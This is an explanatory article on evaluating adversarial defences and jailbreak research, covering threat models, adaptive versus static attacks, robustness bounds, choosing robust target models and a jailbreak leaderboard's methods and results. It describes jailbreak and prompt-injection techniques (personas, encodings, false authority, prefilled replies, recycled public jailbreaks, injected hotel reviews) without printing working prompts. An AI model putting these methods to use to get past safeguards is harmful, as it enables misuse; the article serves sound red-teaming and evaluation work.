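# Choosing Strong Baselines and Robust Targets When Evaluating Adversarial Defences

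## What a defence claim says and why testing can overstate it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how to stop them. Much of it deals with adversarial inputs, which are pictures, messages or documents built to make a model that is already trained and in use do the wrong thing. Researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004 and image-recognising neural networks in 2013, and the work has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Defences have followed each new kind of attack, but most have not lasted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published defences that had been tested only against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke.

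Someone who proposes a defence claims that attacks will fail, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but a test shows only that the attacks tried were unsuccessful. How strongly the test supports the claim depends on which attacks the testers used, what system they attacked, and exactly what the defender claimed.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change that makes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) label it wrongly. If a stop sign has a few black and white stickers on it, a driver still sees a stop sign, but an image classifier may label it a speed-limit sign. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an altered version $x'$ of an image $x$ as an adversarial example if the distance $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$ is small and $c(x')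 \neq c^*(x)$, where $c$ gives the classifier's label and $c^*$ gives the true label. The distance is often the largest change to any one pixel value. A typical limit is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

A jailbreak gets a language model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a user how to build a bomb, but give the instructions when the user presents the request as a scene in a story.

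Prompt injection mostly concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools to read web pages, send messages or make payments. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel, and one of the guest reviews contains an instruction for the agent to pay money into the reviewer's account. If the agent pays, the injection has worked. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives hotel reviews and emails as examples of places to plant such an instruction. The attacker needs only the ability to post something that the agent will read.

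Jailbreaks and prompt injections look alike as text but need different defences. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and a refusal is often the right outcome. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and has asked for something legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still complete the task, such as booking a hotel. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that drops the user's task whenever it meets a suspicious review has not solved the problem.

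Moving from images to language also made the problem vaguer. A stop sign has one correct label, and anyone can measure how far an altered picture is from the original, but a chatbot has no single task to secure. *Position* (2025), whose full title denies that the field is making any progress on language models, argues that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones, on which progress was already slow.

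### Targets, attacks and baselines

The target is the model or system under attack, including its defences. Researchers usually evaluate classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. For language models, they use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals that an attack achieves within its budget.

Neither number means much without a baseline to compare it with. A baseline attack is an existing attack that researchers use to test a defence or to compare with a new attack. A baseline defence is what a new defence has to improve on, which is either an existing defence or, at the least, the same system with no defence. The undefended system is easy to leave out, but a result from Ma and colleagues shows why it matters. Their standard injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, a small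 Anthropic model, so even a filter that did nothing would have appeared to stop almost every attack.

A static attack is an input, or a list of inputs, that does not change in response to the defence. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for prompt injection, includes a static attack that its makers wrote once by hand. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised using knowledge of the particular defence, which can come from reading how the defence works or from trying inputs against it and observing the results. Ma and colleagues built an attack that learned by trial and error. Their program gives a language model the record of earlier injections and their scores, then asks it to guess the type of defence and write a new injection. After six rounds, the program keeps the best one. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injected text, let through 0.0% of the static attacks on an agent running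 GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but the same filter let through 28.0% of the six-round attacks.

Researchers differ on which borderline attacks count as adaptive. He and colleagues include any attacker who observes the deployed system and revises the injection accordingly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) are stricter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they criticise researchers who run an existing optimisation algorithm unchanged against a new defence and treat its failure as evidence that the defence works. Such an algorithm is not static, because it responds to the target, but nobody has checked whether the defence happens to disable it. The stricter usage is therefore safer for judging a defence.

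### The threat model

A claim that a system is "robust" can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

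Attackers' goals vary. An attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one. The makers of a malware detector care a lot about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs that get flagged as malicious. Someone attacking an agent may want it to use a tool the user never asked for, or to use the right tool with the wrong details, such as a different account number.

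The budget limits both how far the attacker may alter the input, for instance by at most 0.031 per pixel, and how much effort the attacker may spend in queries, computing time or money. The first limit decides which altered images count, while the second affects only how thoroughly the attacker can search among them. Researchers are wary of defences that depend on the second limit. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, could think of no reasonable threat model in which an attacker can run 10 or 100 steps of a standard search but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues likewise grant the attacker plenty of computing power, since they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They allow that real security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors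 can break in 24 hours does not have that kind of security.

The threat model also limits which attacks count against a defence. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes of up to 1.5 under one distance measure, Carlini and colleagues hold that a successful attack under another measure is useful to know about but does not break the defence, because the claim did not cover it.

Access usually comes in three levels, and Nasr and colleagues define them as follows.

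- **White-box.** The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient tells the attacker, for every part of the input, which direction of change would make the model's answer worse and how fast, so the search can proceed by small steps downhill.
- **Black-box with scores.** The attacker can submit any input and gets back the model's score for each possible label or next word. There are no gradients to read off, but the attacker can estimate them by nudging the input in random directions and comparing the scores.
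- **Black-box with outputs only.** The attacker sees the final label or the finished text and nothing else. With a classifier it is still possible to feel along the boundary where the label flips. With a language model the attacker rewrites the prompt and tries again.

NIST adds a grey-box range for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker with more access can do everything an attacker with less access can, so a system that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow. This is why white-box testing became the norm for image classifiers, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits it with the most accurate measurement of robustness. However, current algorithms may not find every attack that white-box access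 makes possible. Text does not change smoothly the way pixel values do, and Nasr and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, most of which need no gradients.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design. The enemy will sooner or later capture the equipment or bribe a clerk, and the cipher should still be secure as long as the key stays secret. Part of the reasoning is that an army can change a key overnight, while a new design takes years.

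Security researchers have applied Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. For example, He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for anything a defender keeps secret: it must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each input meets these conditions, provided the attacker knows how it is generated. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what one output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

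The obvious objection is that few real attackers have the weights of a commercial model, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. According to an essay in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a large machine-learning conference, deployed systems have become more robust in practice, mostly because they are closed and complicated, but being closed also makes them harder to evaluate. A company may fairly count this as protection for its present users. A researcher who publishes a method for others to install can hardly do the same, because the design is public from the start. Secrecy also does not always give much protection, as in the PIGuard test, where the attacker did not know which defence was running or whether there was one.

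### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Suppose the threat model is settled. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $S(x)$ be the set of everything that the attacker may turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. The true robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

The part in brackets is 1 if the classifier labels every member of $S(x)$ correctly and 0 if it gets any wrong. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case result over inputs to give $R$.

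Hardly anyone can compute it. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images, consists of 3,072 colour values. If each may move up or down by as many as 8 levels, there are up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions of that one picture. A tester runs some attacks instead, and these produce a much smaller set $T(x)$ of altered images, all of them inside $S(x)$. The measured robust accuracy is

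$$\hat{R} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in T(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big] \;\geq\; R.$$

The inequality holds because the worst case in part of a set cannot be worse than the worst case in the whole set. This is true of each input, so it is also true of the average.

An invented example with ten images shows the size of the effect. The classifier labels nine of them correctly when there is no attack. The last column represents an exhaustive search that no tester could perform in practice.

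| Image | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Worse of A and B | Every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
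| 8 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **70%** | **60%** | **50%** | **20%** |

A tester using only attack A would report 70%, and one using both attacks would report 50%. The second figure is 50% rather than 60% because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so the tester takes the worse result for each image before averaging. Both testers would be reporting honestly, but their figures are far too high because images 5, 6 and 7 have fatal alterations that neither attack found.

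Testing can understate robustness if the attacks go outside the threat model or the results are scored incorrectly. A small sample can do the same if it happens to contain unusually fragile images. Adding images reduces this sampling error, but it does not reduce the gap between $\hat{R}$ and $R$. Testing a million images with attack A would give a very precise but wrong estimate, and only better attacks would narrow the gap.

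Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, named this gap obscurity and measured how large it could get. They work with risk, where higher is worse, so in their notation a test underestimates it. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had an accuracy of 75% under its original evaluation. A stronger attack reduced this to 0%, so all of the apparent robustness was obscurity. When tested the same way, a model trained on attacked images (a method called adversarial training) stayed close to its original 47%. The worse defence had the higher original score, so a reader could not have used those scores to tell which was sounder. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) likewise notes that any attack short of the optimum yields an upper bound on robust accuracy, which "may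 give a false sense of security".

For language models, a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate, even when the attack is adaptive. PIGuard's 28.0%, for example, is the highest rate that one program found in six rounds. In a few of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, mainly against defences that were already weak, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. This happened because they required the adaptive attack to produce something different from the injections it started with. A careful reader would take the higher figure in each case.

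A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. For some models, one can prove that no permitted alteration of a given image will change the label. If someone proved this only for image 9 in the table, the true robust accuracy would lie between 10% and 50%. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that the existing methods mostly suit models designed with proof in mind, and that a proof about particular images does not cover other images.

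### One success against any number of failures

Athalye and colleagues observe that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed. How much the attack must achieve depends on the claim. A single jailbreak refutes a developer's claim that no jailbreak works. Attacks A and B together refute a claim of at least 60% robust accuracy on the ten images above, though neither does so alone.

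Failed attacks cannot prove that a defence is robust. There may be a successful attack that nobody tried, and an attack that somebody did try may have failed because of a mistake, such as a badly chosen setting. Carlini and colleagues regard such mistakes as very common and hard to catch. Running many random trials does not help much either. If a system fails on average once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, concludes that results depend on the attack budget. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

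Failed attacks are evidence that a defence works, and the evidence is stronger the harder the attackers tried. Adversarial training has earned more trust than most defences because capable people tried to break it and its claims held up. They re-examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. Defences for language models have had little testing of this kind, and when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve of them in 2025, they broke most.

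A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Carlini illustrates this with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Everyone knows how to break it, so an inventor proposes shifting by 14 instead and truthfully reports that the known attack no longer works. Carlini estimated in 2018 that well over half of about 200 papers on defences had already managed to stop existing attacks, so another defence that did only this added nothing. Carlini also warned against comparing a new defence that stops 90% of fixed attacks with an old one that stops 10% of adaptive attacks, a comparison then common in the literature, because the two numbers measure different things. A low attack success rate is not suspicious in itself. Ma and colleagues found that some defences held up well under adaptive attack, chiefly ones that restrict what an agent may do and do not rely on recognising hostile text.

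Testing can also overstate an attack if the target is weak. Evidence for an attack is easier to check than evidence for a defence, since readers can see the harmful output. But a jailbreak might succeed on 95 of 100 harmful requests against a model that would have answered 93 of them if asked directly. According to the essay in ICLR Blogposts, attack papers should test systems that somebody claims are robust and that have been trained against jailbreaks, using requests that the system's own policy forbids, because otherwise the findings probably will not transfer to other systems.

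## Choosing a target that simple attacks do not already break

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando asks attack researchers to choose targets that somebody claims are robust and to elicit responses that the target's own policy forbids. An attack on Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal computation once it starts to produce harmful text, would qualify, but a new fictional scenario for a model that such scenarios already break would not, even if it raised the success rate by a few points.

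Rando expects that findings on other systems will probably not transfer, and some evidence now supports this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 1,500 prepared attacks against several commercial models. It found that 448 of them worked reliably against Grok 4.5 in at least one field of misuse, but none did against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other attacks found on weak systems have worked on newer or larger ones. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and used it unchanged on the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It succeeded on 100% of their harmful requests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes a 2023 case in which attacks that researchers had optimised on open models also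 broke the largest commercial models, until the developers updated some of them.

Attacks seem to transfer between systems with similar defences and to fail against systems that are much better defended. A result on a weak target can therefore support a claim about other weak targets, but not the claim most attack researchers want to make, which is that their method threatens language models in general.

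Attacking a weak system can also be worthwhile because it may expose a real vulnerability, a reason Rando's argument does not address. *Position* distinguishes research into real vulnerabilities from research aimed at scientific understanding, and asks authors to declare which they are doing. If millions of people use a model and an old trick makes it explain how to build a weapon, the public should hear about it, even if the trick teaches other researchers little.

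### Uses for a weak target

A researcher can test the code for a new attack by running it against an undefended model that an older attack breaks every time. If the new attack fails there, the code probably has a bug. Failure against a strong commercial system is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a bug, a good defence or a bad idea.

Weak targets are also good for studying mechanisms. On a small open model, researchers can read the internal activations, compute gradients and repeat an experiment thousands of times. For this kind of work, *Position* recommends narrow, formal problems, like the limits on pixel changes used for images. It argues that a field that cannot solve these has little hope of solving open-ended ones. The target can be weak as long as the paper's conclusion is about the mechanism.

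Researchers testing a defence should choose an undefended model that the baseline attacks often break. They show that a filter works by comparing the same model with and without it, so the attacks have to succeed often when the filter is absent. Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a poor choice because the standard injection hardly ever fooled it, even without a defence. Researchers testing a new attack should instead choose a defended system that the baseline attacks do not break.

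### Screening a candidate

A tester can find out fairly cheaply whether a system is a robust target by starting with no attack and working upwards.

The tester starts with direct requests, sending each harmful request unchanged several times, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 requests ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. All four would pass this stage, including the two that later broke hundreds of times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also pass, since it refused every direct request that Struppek and colleagues made.

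Public static attacks come next, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fails against them. These attacks are worth trying both word for word and reworded, because a system that blocks only the published wording has not really passed. Developers often patch the exact text of widely circulated jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues took ideas from published attacks and wrote new versions.

The third stage combines simple attacks, such as a fictional setting and an encoded request. A program can assemble many combinations and try each on a handful of requests. If some combinations work on most of the requests, the tester should look for another target or report that this one was weak.

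The attacks used to screen targets should match the threat model. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker rephrased and escalated after each refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the models ranked differently on the two tests. In conversation, the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate on single messages but the lowest of all in conversation, about 8%. Screening with single messages alone would therefore have ranked Nova 2 Lite as less robust than GPT-5.4, even though it resisted conversational attacks better.

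A model that refuses everything passes every stage of the screen, so the screen should include some harmless requests, and the tester should reject a target that refuses many of them. The tester should also choose the target before running the new attack, because almost any attack would look good if the tester tried it on ten systems and reported only the three where it did well.

### When every attack succeeds, or none does

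Struppek and colleagues tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recycled public jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded 100% of the time. A message that invented a privileged identity for the user took about 45 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The third attack, which planted the opening of a compliant answer in the model's own reply, took about 150 minutes and also succeeded 99.6% of the time. These results give almost no evidence about which attack is strongest, even though the quickest one scored highest, because the target was too weak to reveal differences between them.

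A target that simple attacks already break creates a ceiling effect. If an older attack succeeds on a share $b$ of requests, a new one can raise the success rate by at most $1-b$. When the older attack succeeds on 98 requests out of 100, the new one can succeed on at most two more, and a couple of scoring mistakes could account for the whole difference.

The leaderboard contains a clear case of the opposite problem, a floor effect. An expert's attacks broke Grok 4.5 about 12 times as often as randomly assembled ones, but neither kind produced a reliable jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher who tested only those two models would have concluded that expertise made no difference.

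A set of targets of graded difficulty avoids both problems, because the attacks' success rates are likely to differ on at least some of them. Such a set is easy to assemble from current models. In Cisco's conversations, the success rate ranged from about 8% to 88%. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan's testers, using up to 15 attacks in each case, compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A researcher who can test only one model can create targets of graded difficulty by adding defences to it one at a time, which also keeps everything else constant between targets.

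On a hard target, reporting each attack's success rate can reveal differences that a count of reliable jailbreaks hides. If an evaluation counts only attacks that pass a 75% success threshold, an attack that works on 40% of requests scores zero, the same as one that works on none.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, published its leaderboard in July 2026. It is effectively a very large version of the third screening stage, run on flagship models from four companies.

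Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance as a missing passage in an invented technical manual. Another 21 are additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text by encoding it or turning it into a picture, and the last 6 are fixed follow-up messages to send after the model's first reply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

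A program drew 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random. One experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built 500 more from blocks that tend to work in practice. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert could not rely mostly on one favourite strategy.

The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every variant on every request against four models would have meant 2.16 million attacks, so the researchers narrowed down the variants in stages, judging each one separately for each model and domain.

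| Stage | Requests per domain | Success needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

A variant passed the last stage, and counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain, if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests. The first stage required only four successes in eight requests. This low bar makes sense because a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of clearing it, while one that works on 30% has only about a one-in-five chance, so the stage discards few good attacks and most weak ones. The final stage reuses the 32 requests on which a variant has already done well, which slightly inflates the scores of borderline variants. However, the automated scoring missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised, so the counts are probably too low overall.

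| Model | Random variants that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert variants that were universal (of 500) | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Of the expert's hand-made variants, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But ranking the ten combinations of domain and breakable model by success rate gives nearly the same order for both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This suggests that a low-effort random search is enough to show anyone choosing a target where a system is weak, although it greatly understates how weak the system is.

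Newer versions were not reliably stronger. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none either. All these results are from summer 2026. By December, Gray Swan was testing Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, and a researcher who wants to use one of those has to run a new screen on it.

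### What the dollar figures mean

The averages of $58 and $278 are the total cost of the random search on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, this implies a total of roughly $3,700.

The technical results do not support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 was the price of an attack that worked in every domain. An attack counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and nobody found a universal attack for biology on Grok 4.5.

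An average of this kind is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, since an attacker may need only one jailbreak and many of the 63 could be small variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who picks variants at random, tries each on 8 requests, and tests the promising ones on a total of 103. That is enough requests to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

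$$C = \bar c\,\big[\,8 + \bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\cdot\frac{n}{W}\cdot r .$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a variant survives the first 8 requests, so the part up to the closing bracket is the cost of dealing with one variant. $n$ is the number of variants tested and $W$ is roughly how many of them would pass both tests, so the attacker must try about $n/W$ variants to find one that passes. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful variants are all different and rises as more of them are copies of one another.

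By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The models rank in the same order as before, but the domains can rank in a completely different order. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by this method, at $206. A comparison should never mix the two kinds of figure.

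When the search finds nothing, $W$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. That would be absurd, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible combinations. The researchers put in a value of 3 for $W$ instead. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all combinations would work. The chance that $n$ random ones include no success is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of combinations work, and an attacker who searches in the same way must expect to try at least 333 of them. Multiplying by the cost of each gives the lower bound.

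The $14,200 figure is a bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about one attacker in four would find a good one within the first 100. The figure applies only to random search with these 67 building blocks and does not bound the cost of a cleverer method. It is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the formula contains each model's own price per attempt. So it can separate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the two weaker models, but it cannot show whether Fable or Sol is harder to break.

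### The Minimal Standard as a floor

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several companies already run defences that achieve this and have described them publicly, so a model that fails has weaker safeguards than ordinary engineering could provide.

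Passing means much less, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its announcement. The test leaves out every method that repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack in response to its replies. Timm and colleagues accept that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but running them for so many variants and requests would have cost too much. Their own attacks include follow-up messages, but the wording is the same whatever the model replies.

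Researchers choosing a target need to set a minimum level of robustness for it. Breaking a system that fails the standard probably achieves little, because random combinations of old tricks would have broken it too. A new jailbreak can at least show progress if it breaks a system that passes, where the existing adaptive attacks become the baselines to beat. The standard covers only the misuse of chatbots, so researchers in other areas need their own minimum. For image classifiers, an adversarially trained model is the obvious choice. For prompt injection, the target could be an agent that resists both handwritten injections and simple combinations of them.

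Developers may eventually train their models on these building blocks, and testers would then learn less from a pass. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help.

### How long experts take

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures difficulty by how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike the leaderboard, this measure accounts for attackers who learn from each failure and change their approach. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system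 it has tested, so evaluators should expect a robust target to be hard to break but not unbreakable.

The differences within a single model can be almost as large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between companies, the time for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Resistance on the leaderboard also varies by domain, and biology is the only one in which even Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro withstood the attacks. A tester should therefore choose a model and a domain together. For example, Grok 4.5 may be a reasonable target for biological requests but a poor one for cyberattacks.

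Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are, what tricks they already know and how lucky they are. A 40-fold difference is probably too large to be luck, but a difference between 5 hours and 7 may be.

More capable models are only slightly more robust, if at all, so a tester cannot rely on an ordinary capability benchmark to pick robust targets. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an $R^2$ of 0.097, which means that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the rest to how much work companies do on their defences.

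### Open and closed targets

The most robust targets are mostly commercial systems that outsiders can reach only over the internet. Their developers can add filters and monitors around the model, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can switch these off and cheaply train away its refusals. But open models are much better for careful experiments because their weights don't change, other researchers can repeat the work exactly, and white-box attacks are possible.

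It can be hard to know which part of a closed system an attack is testing. When Timm and colleagues sent direct requests to Claude Fable 5, the service blocked all of them before the model wrote anything, so this part of the test measured a filter and not what the model would have said. Companies also stopped the 2023 attacks, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that nobody outside can tell whether the models became more robust or the companies added a filter for the kind of text those attacks used.

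Researchers who probe closed systems may also break the terms of use. Gleave warns in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the legal protection companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Getting permission first is sensible.

A good compromise is to use both. An open model with a published defence lets others check the method, and a closed system shows whether the method works against the defences companies deploy.

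### Recording what the target was

A model's name is not enough to identify a target, because the same model can give very different results under different settings. Cisco's testers attacked Grok 4.1 Fast and succeeded in 88% of conversations with its reasoning mode off, which was the default, and in roughly half as many with it on.

Timm and colleagues list the reasoning level for every model. They ran most models at a high level, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak. They ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium in the first stage because both had held up well in pilot experiments, and they planned to repeat any successful attack at high. Because the levels are listed, readers can tell that this difference is unlikely to have made those two models look more robust than they are, since both resisted the attacks even at the setting that is easier for the attacker.

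Open models need the same care. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one optimised attack on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details that papers often leave out. With the formatting recommended by Meta, the model's developer, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Storing the model's weights at lower precision lowered this to 71%, and removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, lowered it to 47%. With a popular software library's default formatting and a looser filter on the attack text, the success rate was 85%. If an attack paper reports a gain of five percentage points over an earlier method, the gain may come only from a difference in setup.

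For any target, a tester should record the exact version, testing dates, reasoning level, system prompt, reply length limit and any filters. For an open model, the tester should also record the formatting and numerical precision.

Even this does not guarantee that a closed system stays the same, because companies update these systems without saying so. *Position* gives this as a main reason why results on language models are so hard to reproduce. A tester can at least detect large changes by running a small fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the experiment. The set should include some harmless prompts, some harmful ones and some that use a known attack. If the answers shift, the target has probably changed. Alternating between the attacks being compared also helps, because an update partway through then affects both. If a researcher instead runs the old attack in March and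 the new one in May, an update in April could decide the result.

### Choosing the harmful requests

A robust model can look weak if the requests are badly chosen. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a widely used collection, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. A company may have decided to let its model answer these, in which case an attack that "succeeds" on them hasn't bypassed any safeguard. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only content that most or all developers forbid. Rando's condition is stricter because it refers to the particular system's policy, and it suits a study of one model. A comparison between companies needs requests that all their policies forbid.

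Requests that are harmful only because of the intention they state cause a subtler problem. Timm and colleagues give the example of a person who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. If an attack drops the intention, the request only asks how to get a gun, which has lawful answers. The model answers and the tester records a jailbreak, even though the attacker has learned only what an ordinary search would have shown.

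To avoid this, they wrote 180 requests in which the technical content itself is harmful, so reframing cannot make it innocent. Two outside experts rated whether each request made scientific sense, had any real legitimate use, and could be made to sound harmless without changing its substance. The researchers revised the requests that fell short. Experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. A second set of 180 requests states the harmful purpose openly, and a universal jailbreak had to do well on the two sets combined.

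They also asked the four strongest and weakest current models to label every request as harmful or harmless, and counted a refusal to answer as "harmful". All but one of the 1,440 labels were "harmful". Any tester can repeat this check with little effort. If a model does not classify a request as harmful, testers learn little about its defences when it answers.

The number of requests also matters. Beyer and colleagues found that common collections have between 100 and 500 requests, and that researchers often use only part of them, in one case 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 42% to 58%, which is too wide to separate most competing attacks. Results are also hard to compare when researchers pick their own subsets, so it is better to use a whole collection or a subset that the collection's makers fixed in advance.

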